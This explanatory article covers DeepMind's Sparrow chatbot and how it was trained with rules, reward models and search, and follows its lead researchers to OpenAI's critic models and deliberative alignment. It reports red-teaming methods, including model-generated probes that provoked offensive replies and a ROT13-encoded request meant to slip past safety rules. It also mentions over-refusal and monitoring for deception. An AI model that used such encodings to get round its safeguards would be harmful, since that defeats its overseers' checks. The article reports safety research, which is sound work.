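# DeepMind's Sparrow dialogue agent (2022) and the later work of its lead researchers

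## The DeepMind team and its problem before Sparrow

Sparrow was a research chatbot that DeepMind, Alphabet's London AI laboratory, described in September 2022. It answered questions and could search Google and show the passage it had found. DeepMind trained it using people's judgements of its replies, including whether they broke any of 23 written rules. DeepMind built it as a proof of concept and did not release it. Three of the four researchers who led the work later moved to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The senior researcher on the project, Geoffrey Irving, went to the UK government's AI Security Institute and in 2026 co-founded the nonprofit Resolution.

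The project began from a kind of chatbot that was already easy to make and hard to trust.

### Chatbots made from a prompt

A large language model predicts how a text will continue. DeepMind's December 2021 model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on the model, describes how the researchers turned it into a chatbot without further training, by writing an opening text, or prompt. The prompt said that a User and Gopher would converse and that Gopher would do its best to answer, and then gave a sample conversation. Whatever a real user typed was added to the end, after the label "User:", and the model almost always continued in the same format, with a line for Gopher.

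The prompt worked better than one might expect. It called for inclusive, harmless language, and Irving recalled in episode 16 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that the chatbot would usually decline or complain when someone used pejorative terms to it. With a bit more effort, people could trick it into using those terms itself. Overall, he said, such models could do many things but could not do any of them reliably.

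DeepMind soon replaced Gopher with Chinchilla, a smaller and better model. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), its researchers trained more than 400 models to find the best way to use a fixed amount of computation. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The researchers found that N and D should grow in proportion (if one doubles, the other should too) and that the large models of the day were trained on far too little text for their size. To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and four times its data, so training took about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla beat Gopher and models of up to 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. Its ratio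 of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule is optimal only for training with a fixed amount of computation. Developers who care about the cost of running a model deliberately train a small one on far more text.

Sparrow's starting point was Dialogue-Prompted Chinchilla (DPC), which is Chinchilla with only a hand-written prompt added. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) also used DPC as the baseline for measuring Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*.

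### How the prompted chatbots failed

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the blog post that introduced Sparrow, says that chatbots of this type could invent facts, use discriminatory language and encourage unsafe behaviour. The most detailed evidence on what they said to people comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Red teaming means deliberately searching for a system's failures. Companies had mostly paid people to do it, which is slow and limits the variety of failures found, so the DeepMind group used another language model instead.

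The researchers gave one copy of Gopher only the words "List of questions to ask someone" and the number 1, and it wrote half a million questions. The Gopher chatbot answered them, and the researchers scored every answer with a smaller model they had trained to recognise offensive text. This model flagged 18,444 answers (3.7%), although only 2.3% of the questions were offensive. The chatbot called people idiots, said it wished to be invisible so it could spy on others, and told a joke about dyslexic people that occurred 546 times in its training text.

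Some failures could have sent people to the wrong place for help. When the researchers had the questioning model ask for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one. Many were made up, but some were real. The chatbot gave out a hospital's number as its own, and gave a suicide hotline number to a user who had asked only whom to call.

These counts come from a classifier, and Perez and colleagues warn that such classifiers produce both false positives and false negatives. Glaese and colleagues also report that in ordinary use, DPC produced language they considered harmful only infrequently, or when users provoked it. Still, a fault in one reply out of 27 is serious for any system with many users.

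Writing a better prompt was unlikely to solve the problem, partly because prompts have side effects. The Gopher chatbot spoke favourably of some religious minorities and often offensively about white men, which Perez and colleagues put down to the wording of the prompt. At the rival company Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had people try to make models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters produce harmful output. This was no harder with larger models when they had only a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, but it did get harder with size when the models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

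### Learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exists because nobody can write a program that computes whether a reply is good. The method learns a stand-in for that judgement from people. Developers sample several replies from the model to the same question, and people read them side by side and pick the one they prefer. From thousands of such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a single score. They adjust it until the scores predict the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then in the form that Sparrow's developers used

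P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

so that equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that about 73% of choices should go to A. After that comes trial and error. The chatbot generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the chatbot's parameters towards whatever scored well. Then people compare the improved model's replies, and the cycle starts again.

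When this last stage is pushed too hard, the model keeps repeating one trick that works. Perez and colleagues saw this when they used the same technique on their question-writing model, rewarding it for every offensive reply it provoked. More than 40% of its questions then succeeded in provoking one, but 78% contained the word "invisible", and most of those asked roughly what you would do if nobody could see you. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for the next token have drifted from those it started with. Perez and colleagues got these results with the weakest penalty they tried.

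The deeper weakness is that a comparison records which reply a rater preferred but not why. The rater may have found the other reply rude, false, off topic or just clumsy. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) noticed that their raters often chose between answers by structure rather than content; one rater complained of pairs that gave much the same information in different words. A reward model trained on such choices cannot separate the reasons behind them. To address this, the team wrote rules for Sparrow and had raters judge its replies against one rule at a time.

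Rules do not help a rater who doesn't know the facts. On the AXRP podcast, Irving gave the example of asking how long George Washington lived. He said that showing a rater only the answer and asking whether it is right "is stupid". Raters who can't check an answer will reward it for being plausible, whether or not it is true, and the chatbot will learn to give plausible answers.

### GopherCite

Menick and colleagues tried to give raters evidence they could use to check an answer. Their system, GopherCite, was a version of Gopher that answered a question and supported the answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. It passed the user's question to Google Search, read the top results, wrote a batch of candidate answers with quotations, and returned the one its reward model scored highest. To guarantee that the quotations were genuine, the researchers restricted the model's output,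 while it was quoting, to strings that occurred in the source.

Raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply in conversation, and as supported if the quotation alone convinced them that the whole answer was true. The researchers kept only raters who agreed with the researchers' own preferences at least 85% of the time, and collected 33,242 rated pairs for the reward model.

On factual questions that people had typed into Google, 80% of the answers from GopherCite's best version were both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% of reference answers written by people. GopherCite's figure was 67% on questions from a Reddit forum that call for longer explanations. When the system could decline the third of questions on which its reward model gave the lowest scores, the results rose to 90% and 80%. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so the margin of error is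 six or seven points either way.

The breakdown of those numbers is worth a look, since it shows which part of RLHF was doing the work:

| GopherCite version | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good examples, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best of 64 by reward model | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of many by reward model | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

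Picking the best of many answers helped more than reinforcement learning did, and a version without reinforcement learning scored highest on the factual questions. The valuable part was the reward model, which Sparrow would use both for training and for choosing among candidate replies.

GopherCite did not make the model more truthful. Menick and colleagues found no improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions. The system relied on whatever pages Google returned, and a quotation can support an answer even if it comes from a page that is wrong or about a fictional world. When asked on AXRP how many of the supported answers were true, Irving said the team had no good estimate, though he thought false ones were quite infrequent.

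### Irving's team and scalable oversight

Both papers were part of a larger plan. According to a biography from LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, Geoffrey Irving led a team at OpenAI called Reflection before leading DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, 2022), a job advertisement from May 2022, describes his team and a sister group, the Alignment Team. The Alignment Team ran many small projects, while Irving's team ran a few large ones on DeepMind's strongest models. The stated aim of Irving's team was to get highly capable systems to do what people want, even when people have trouble knowing what that is.

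Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which means finding methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably check unaided. Irving explained on AXRP that a model may base an answer on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its full reasons are too long to inspect. People therefore need a way of interacting with the model that brings out the small part of those reasons that decides the answer. Irving had proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. He was still building towards this in 2022. GopherCite supplied the checkable facts that a chain of argument has to end with, and the red-teaming work was a primitive case of one model attacking another.

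Sparrow was part of the same plan. Glaese and colleagues write that they chose dialogue partly to gain experience and build infrastructure for using it for supervision, so that a chatbot could one day help people judge another system's behaviour.

Irving conceded that this programme assumes a model can be made to take part in the explaining, roughly in good faith, and he left that question largely to others. He also conceded that it makes AI more capable, because a method that turns weak human signals into good performance is useful to anyone building a stronger system. He accepted that this might speed up the arrival of the systems he worried about, but justified the work on the ground that oversight had to keep pace with them, a judgement that the 2022 results could neither confirm nor refute.

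### Who led Sparrow

The Sparrow paper has 34 authors and lists four as equal first authors: Amelia Glaese, Nat McAleese, Maja Trębacz (the papers print "Trebacz") and John Aslanides. Its statement of contributions credits Glaese, Trębacz and McAleese with designing the model and names Glaese and McAleese as technical leads. Aslanides helped lead work on the infrastructure for training and running the model. Irving, the last author, supervised the project with McAleese and Lisa Anne Hendricks.

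Most of them had worked together on the two earlier papers. Glaese, McAleese, Aslanides and Irving co-wrote both, and Trębacz was one of GopherCite's three joint first authors.

Amelia Glaese, named on the red-teaming and Sparrow papers, and Mia Glaese, named on the GopherCite paper, are almost certainly the same person. None of the three papers explains the difference, but the surname, employer and circle of co-authors match, all three papers date from the same year, and Glaese and colleagues refer to GopherCite as "our previous work".

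## How Sparrow was trained, how it scored and why it was not released

Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow on the usual comparisons between replies and on judgements of whether a reply broke any of 23 short, plain-English rules.

### The rules

| Subject | What the rules cover |
|---|---|
| Abusive language | Threats, insults, hateful comments, stereotypes, microaggressions |
| Risky advice | Medical, legal and financial advice |
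| Posing as a person | Claiming a human identity, a body, preferences or opinions |
| False claims | Misinformation and conspiracy theories |
| Quality of conversation | Staying on topic, not repeating itself |

Most of the rules are prohibitions that anyone can understand, such as "don't make threatening statements", "do not offer financial advice" and "do not pretend to have a human identity". In one sample conversation DeepMind published, Sparrow answered questions about the International Space Station, and the user then asked whether it would like to go to space. Sparrow replied that it was a computer program and couldn't go anywhere.

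The researchers drew the rules from failures they had seen in DPC, from published work on the harms of language models and from talks with experts. To find out whether these specific rules were more useful than one general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful", they collected 1,078 conversations with DPC. In 538 of them, people tried to make the chatbot break one particular rule. In the other 540, people tried to make it break the general rule, with the specific ones listed as examples. Other raters then checked the conversations against all the rules.

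People who tried to make the model break one specific rule were more likely to get it to break that rule than people who tried to elicit harm in general. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which probers seldom tried to elicit even when it was on the list in front of them. Raters also agreed more when judging whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53) than when judging it against the general rule (0.37). On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even at 0.53, raters disagreed a good deal, and Sparrow was trained on judgements like these.

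A fixed list of rules also misses some harms. Among 566 conversations aimed at the general rule, the researchers found at least 19 with harms that none of their specific rules covered, all involving misinformation or dangerous information.

### Two kinds of data, two reward models

In the comparisons, only some replies came with a passage from the web, so the raters' choices also indicated when evidence was worth showing. Raters usually continued the conversation by writing the user's next message.

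In the other task, adversarial probing, each participant received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then rated how clearly Sparrow had broken or followed it. As training went on, participants talked to newer versions of Sparrow, and the researchers added those conversations to the data.

The data from each task trained a separate reward model, and both models started as copies of Chinchilla. The preference reward model learned from the comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF. The rule reward model took a rule and a conversation as input and estimated the chance that the chatbot had broken that rule, so one model could handle all 23 rules. Chinchilla had already learned something of what "threatening" or "financial advice" means, so the developers did not have to teach each rule from scratch, and examples collected for one rule could help with a similar one.

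Glaese and colleagues compared this design with a classifier that only labelled conversations safe or unsafe. They trained both on 70% of the 538 rule-specific conversations and tested them on the rest. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random rule-breaking conversation as worse than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model that read the rules scored 0.85 and the general classifier 0.77. With half the training data, they scored 0.81 and 0.69, so the model that read the rules did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. Needing less data matters because collecting it means paying people to provoke abuse and read it.

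### Searching and choosing a reply

The developers added search queries and search results to the dialogue as two new kinds of labelled turn, alongside those of the user and the chatbot. When Sparrow writes a query, a separate program sends it to Google and inserts a passage of up to 500 characters from a result into the conversation. Sparrow then writes its reply with that passage included in its input, and the user sees the passage next to the reply.

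In its full version, Sparrow did not commit itself to searching or not searching. It wrote four replies without a search and four more after searches, and the reward models ranked all eight. This step is called reranking. For a single rule, the score of a reply is

score = exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(a)) × q

where r is the reply's preference score, a is an average preference score, and q is the estimated chance that the reply follows the rule. The fraction is the chance that a person would prefer this reply to an average one. With several rules, the second factor comes from multiplying the estimates for each.

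Suppose a = 0 and a user describes a rash. One reply names a disease and recommends a cream. People like direct answers, so its preference score is 2, but the rule reward model gives it a 20% chance of following the rule against medical advice. The other reply suggests seeing a doctor. It has a preference score of 0.5 and an estimated 95% chance of following the rule.

| Reply | Chance of beating an average reply | Chance of following the rule | Score |
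|---|---|---|---|
| Names a disease and a cream | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Suggests a doctor | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

Sparrow would send the user to a doctor. But a risk of breaking the rule does not automatically disqualify a reply. If the rule reward model had given the first reply a 70% chance of following the rule, that reply would have scored 0.62 and been chosen. The choice depends on how accurate the two estimates are.

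In a test of 631 turns, Sparrow's decision whether to show evidence matched the raters' view of whether a reply needed outside facts about 90% of the time, although it had not been trained directly to make that judgment. In 7% of cases raters wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, but in about half of these they changed their minds once they saw the reply. Some of the rest were medical questions that Sparrow had rightly declined to answer.

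### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reranking only selects among replies the model has already written, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to write better ones. In each training episode, the model received an unfinished conversation and wrote the next turn. The reward combined the scores from both reward models, so breaking a rule lowered the reward even for a reply that raters would be likely to favor.

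Sparrow's training required many conversations. Some began with questions from the Reddit forum that the GopherCite team had used, and others were raters' conversations with earlier versions of Sparrow. The rest came from self-play, in which the model wrote the user's turns as well as its own. Each extended conversation could serve as the start of another exercise, so the model could train on long conversations without a person writing the user's turns in every one.

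Glaese and colleagues also trained a simpler version by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate replies that people had rated highly. Comparing Sparrow with this version helps show how much reinforcement learning added.

### How often the evidence held up

In Sparrow's best-known result, its evidence supported its answers to factual questions 78% of the time. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and supported, the same two tests used for GopherCite, but now during a conversation. In this table, "best of 8" means that the reward models picked from eight candidates.

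| Version | Plausible and supported, when it gave evidence | Factual turns where it gave evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DPC, always searching | 61% | 100% |
| DPC, choosing whether to search | 70% | 70% |
| DPC, best of 8 | 71% | 88% |
| Imitation, choosing whether to search | 57% | 84% |
| Imitation, best of 8 | 76% | 91% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 68% | 87% |
| Sparrow (reinforcement learning, best of 8) | 78% | 84% |

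The 78% covers only the 220 replies for which Sparrow gave evidence, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of about five points. Sparrow gave evidence on 84% of factual turns, so about 66% of all factual turns got a plausible reply with good support. For DPC with compulsory search, the same calculation gives 61%. This gap is much smaller than the one between 78% and 61%, the figures that *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary in the newsletter The Batch, compares. As with GopherCite, much of the improvement came from choosing among candidate replies. The imitation version with eight candidates was two points behind Sparrow, well within the margin of error.

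The researchers also compared Sparrow with the older GopherCite on 121 of GopherCite's test questions. The two had similar rates of supported answers (54% for Sparrow, 59% for GopherCite), but raters preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time. Sparrow used a much smaller model and four candidate answers per question instead of 16, and it could handle follow-up questions, which GopherCite could not.

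Supported answers can still be false, so some of the researchers used outside sources to check the claims in 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a DPC that could not search. They rated 82% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, compared with 63% of DPC's. The figures for answers that were true without qualification were 63% and 44%. The study was small and the developers were rating their own system, though they published the conversations and their ratings. They also warned that anyone looking for Sparrow's mistakes would easily find them. The people who held the conversations called Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy 69% of the time, and DPC 54%.

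### Breaking the rules

Glaese and colleagues measured both how often Sparrow broke its rules and how much people liked its answers, because a chatbot that refused to answer any question would break no rules about harm, but nobody would want to use it.

To measure popularity, the researchers had raters choose among three replies: one from the version under test, one from a DPC that never searched and one from a DPC that always did. They used two baselines to keep raters from simply picking whichever reply had evidence, or whichever had none. The conversations started from 200 opening messages, half from the Reddit forum and half from people told to ask factual questions. Reranking raised the preference rate of every kind of model. Sparrow with reinforcement learning and eight candidates had the best combination of popularity and resistance to probing.

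Sparrow broke a rule in 8% of cases when people tried to make it do so. This figure covers only the first 18 rules and excludes cases where the rater was unsure. Published accounts differ on the rate for the baseline, DPC. DeepMind's announcement put it at roughly three times Sparrow's, which would be about 24%, while *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot* gives 20%.

Training did not help Sparrow follow the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected several causes. Sparrow could often find a convincing web page to support a reply it should not have given, both on medical questions and even for stereotyped opinions. The team had also collected less data on these rules to spare the raters. And many of the people who compared replies had never seen the rules, so they may have rewarded replies that broke them. If so, the preference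 reward model sometimes worked against the rule reward model.

### Bias that no single reply reveals

Every rule applies to a single reply or conversation, but some harms show up only across many of them. The paper's example is a chatbot that never says women make poor scientists but rarely mentions a woman when asked about notable scientists. A rater reading any one of those answers would find nothing wrong with it.

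The researchers looked for such patterns using three sets of test questions on which a model can lean towards a stereotype or against it. Winogender and Winobias test which person a model links a pronoun to. BBQ has questions about people from different social groups, sometimes without enough information to answer them. The models scored above zero on all three sets, on a scale from −1 (always challenging the stereotype) to 1 (always reinforcing it).

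Reinforcement learning made this bias worse. The score on Winogender rose slightly, from 0.06 for the original model to 0.10 for Sparrow, and the increase on BBQ's ambiguous questions was significant. So a model can rely more on stereotypes when it has to guess, even as it gets better at following a rule against them when people probe it.

### Why DeepMind held it back

DeepMind announced Sparrow on 22 September 2022 as a "research model and proof of concept". In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Irving said Sparrow was not being deployed because the team thought it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". Asked whether it might end up in a general assistant or a more specialised product, he said they were not close to that.

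Some of the flaws were in the rules, which DeepMind called preliminary. It said that a better set would need input from policy makers, social scientists, ethicists and the people such systems affect. Irving told VentureBeat that DeepMind's researchers obviously could not be the only ones to decide on the rules. He expected a larger set to need a few high-level rules, with a lot of detail about particular cases under them. The work had also been only in English, and he wanted a future system to give consistent answers across languages.

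Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at CVS Health whom VentureBeat also interviewed, called Sparrow a step in the right direction but doubted that fixed rules would last. He argued that norms change and that a rule can be right in most cases but miss rare and sensitive ones, so he preferred a system that learns its rules and adjusts them over time. With such a system, people would not have to foresee every case, but they would lose the ability to read the rules and object to them, which Sparrow's design gives anyone.

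On 30 November 2022, about ten weeks after Sparrow was announced, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had also learned from human feedback. It quickly became a sensation. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told the Swiss journalist Fulterer (2023), in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, that the public's reaction had surprised him, because Google and DeepMind knew such systems well and had chosen not to release theirs. He still worried about their reliability, and said that invented answers do little harm in a chatbot meant for entertainment but are more serious in medical advice.

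In January 2023, TIME reported that DeepMind was considering releasing Sparrow in a "private beta", a trial for a limited group, some time that year. It attributed the delay to DeepMind's wish to add features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. The Decoder's *Google may use Deepmind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor* called the plan notable because DeepMind had so far worked mainly as a research institute and left consumer products to Google. In March, Axios still expected a wider release that year (*AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky*, 2023). Hassabis told Axios that "of course, you have to respond to the current dynamics", but said that Google's earlier caution had come from responsibility, not fear.

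The pressure on Google was certainly real, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT forced DeepMind to change its mind. TIME's reporter later wrote, in Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that he had interviewed Hassabis a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The article based on that interview compares Sparrow with ChatGPT, so at least part of it dates from after the launch, but Hassabis may already have had a beta in mind when they spoke.

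DeepMind did not release Sparrow to the public. Google responded to ChatGPT with Bard, which Axios listed as a separate chatbot from Sparrow. None of this coverage documents the use of Sparrow in Bard or its successor, Gemini.

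## Glaese, McAleese and Trębacz at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Glaese, McAleese and Trębacz were all at DeepMind when they wrote the Sparrow paper in 2022. The dates of their moves to OpenAI must be inferred mostly from their later publications. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) lists McAleese and Trębacz as OpenAI employees, with Trębacz among its five equal first authors. It credits the work to the scalable oversight group of OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI announced that team in 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, so both had probably joined by May 2024.

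Glaese was at OpenAI by December 2024, when the company's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a paper on teaching models written safety rules, listed Mia Glaese as last author. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a later study, cites the paper with Amelia Glaese as last author, showing that Mia and Amelia are the same person.

### Training a model to find bugs

GopherCite and Sparrow had helped raters check facts by showing them a passage from the web. That doesn't work for code, where the mistake may be one wrong condition in a program that otherwise looks fine. McAleese and colleagues trained a critic model, CriticGPT, to point out errors in another model's output so that a person could judge it better. CriticGPT belonged to the same family as GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time. It read a question and an answer, quoted the parts of the answer it found fault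 with, and wrote a comment under each quotation.

In one example, a user wanted a Python function that would open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT flagged this as insecure because files in a folder such as "/safedir2" would also pass.

Training such a critic on ordinary answers is hard. Many answers contain no serious bug, and a rater who can't find the bug can't tell which critique is right. The researchers therefore created bugs whose location they knew:

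1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, edited a subtle bug into it, and described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the altered code to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The same contractor compared four critiques of the code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description. They rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the bug, whether it left out other serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall.
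4. The researchers trained the critic by RLHF on the overall rankings, much as OpenAI had trained ChatGPT.

Critics did much worse when the researchers trained them only on code without inserted bugs, probably because raters with no known bug to look for agreed less often about which critique was better.

As with Sparrow, the reward model also helped choose the final output. The researchers made the critic start a new quotation, sampled four ways of continuing, kept the best two and repeated the process, which gave 28 critiques after four rounds. They then picked the one with the highest value of

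score = r + b × h

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique quotes, and b is a bonus for each one. Suppose one critique makes two points and has r = 1.5, and another makes five points and has r = 0.9. With b = 0.1 the short critique wins by 1.7 to 1.4, but with b = 0.3 the long one wins by 2.4 to 2.1. The bonus matters because longer critiques catch more real bugs and also report more that don't exist. Changing b lets developers choose a balance without training the critic again, although McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training a chatbot.

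### How the critic compared with paid reviewers

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

Raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. The lower figure is the better guide to practical use, because the critic had trained mainly on inserted bugs. But an earlier rater had already noticed all the ChatGPT mistakes in the set, so even this set favoured bugs that people can see.

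The human reviewers did worse than the models mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also did not know the programming libraries used, and some of the bugs were hard. McAleese and colleagues thought they could surely find people who would beat the models, but they compared the models with the people who were actually checking ChatGPT's code, which is the comparison that matters for RLHF.

The critic's main fault was reporting bugs that did not exist. It did this less often than ChatGPT did when asked for a critique, but much more often than people did. A false report can lead a rater to mark down correct code, so the researchers also tried teams, in which a contractor received the critic's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add more. Contractors often deleted comments and added new ones less often.

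These teams wrote much more thorough critiques than people working alone, and were about as thorough as the critic alone. They made fewer false reports than the critic but more than people without its help. The person mostly filtered out the critic's false complaints, which works as long as the person can recognise them.

The critic was also somewhat useful outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, they asked a second person to review the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable because the first group included only answers in which the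 critic had reported a problem, though picking out such answers is itself useful.

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot trained on critic-assisted ratings turns out better, which is the step that would matter most. They said this was too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They noted that this assumption could be wrong because a critic may remove some human biases but add its own, and a consistent bias in the ratings could do more damage than scattered human error. The tests also used only short pieces of code, not projects spread over several files.

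They also thought that a single critique might be much weaker than debate, where a second model could challenge a false complaint. Research on scalable oversight has since broadened beyond critics. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether language models can do some of the alignment research.

McAleese next appeared publicly in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3 and he posted a thread explaining it. o3 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, o1, and o3 solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, far more than any earlier system. December 2024 is the last firm date for McAleese at OpenAI, and his employer since then is unconfirmed. The last firm date for Trębacz there is the date of the critic paper.

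### Teaching a model the text of its rules

The same ability to reason in writing made a new use of written rules possible. In Sparrow, the rule reward model received the rules as text, and the chatbot learned them only indirectly, from that model's scores. OpenAI argues that learning rules this way takes a lot of data and leaves models unreliable in borderline cases, so that they comply with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

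Deliberative alignment, the method that Melody Guan, Glaese and 13 co-authors introduced in December 2024, teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. It has four stages:

1. The developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. They give a reasoning model requests that raise safety questions, along with the relevant part of OpenAI's policies. The model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, with references to the policy, and then an answer. A reward model that can read the policy filters the results.
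3. They delete the policy from the instructions and train the model to imitate the remaining reasoning and answers. Because the policy is no longer in front of it, the model has to learn what the policy says as well as how to apply it.
4. They use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with the same reward model providing scores.

In OpenAI's published example of this, a user sent a question in ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and told the model to answer without printing the decoded message. The user was asking how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police could not find the owner. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the question, wrote that the encoding was presumably a way to get round the policy, and considered the rule against helping people break the law. It then refused. A model that had only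 learned what harmful requests usually look like might well have missed this one.

Deliberative alignment therefore still uses a separate scorer, both to select training examples and in reinforcement learning. It differs most from Sparrow after training. Sparrow still depended on its reward models to reject bad replies, whereas a model trained by deliberative alignment can recall the relevant rule and apply it while writing a single reply.

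Deliberative alignment also replaces Sparrow's adversarial probing with examples generated automatically from the policies and a set of requests, so nobody has to write or label the answers. Adding a new rule therefore takes much less work, but if the reward model misapplies a policy, the error can spread through the data without a human rater to catch it.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI also starts from written principles, but according to OpenAI, it uses them to produce training labels without teaching the model their text. The blogger Zvi noted both the similarities and the differences in *On Deliberative Alignment*.

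OpenAI compared o1 with its own GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The StrongREJECT test measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer can usually improve one result at the expense of the other. OpenAI reported that o1 improved on both, came close to the maximum score on many of the company's hardest safety tests, and did well in kinds of situation that its safety training had not covered.

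OpenAI ran these tests itself. Unlike the other models, o1 was a reasoning model, so some of its advantage may have come from having time to think rather than from its safety training. The comparison between companies cannot separate the two causes. The method also did not remove all unsafe behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* traces some of what persists in such models to the base model, and looks for ways to reduce it when the model answers. OpenAI said that it was working on monitoring chains of thought for deception, which is a sensible precaution because the method relies so much on what the model writes there.

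### The reorganisation of July 2026

By the summer of 2026 Glaese was OpenAI's vice president of research and head of alignment. On 10 July, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* that her role had expanded to vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to her. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain, another co-author of the deliberative alignment paper, became his interim replacement, reporting to Glaese.

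Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 and had run safety systems since 2024. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, his work covered alignment, rule-based reward systems, and tests for dangerous capabilities. He also co-wrote the deliberative alignment paper, so the change moved authority among people who had worked on the same method.

Chen gave two related reasons in a memo quoted by WIRED. He wrote that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. He also wrote that safety work should be part of developing the most advanced models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A safety team involved during training can change how a model behaves, while one that first sees the model shortly before release can do little except approve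 or delay it. Sparrow and deliberative alignment are both examples of safety work done during training.

Critics worried about who could stop a launch. The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* stresses that Glaese reports to Chen, whose job is research. It argues that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a product than one that reports separately to the top of the company. The faster schedule that Chen cited strengthens this worry because it makes every delay more disruptive. In the passages of his memo that reporters quoted, Chen writes about shaping launch decisions, not blocking them. Whether the critics are right depends largely on whether Glaese or Jain can stop a launch that the research leadership wants, which is not clear from the new job titles.

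OpenAI's history gave the critics some support. The company had promised 20% of its computing power to the new Superalignment team, where McAleese and Trębacz worked on critic models. It closed the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its 16-month-old Mission Alignment team in February 2026. According to The Next Web, the July change was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

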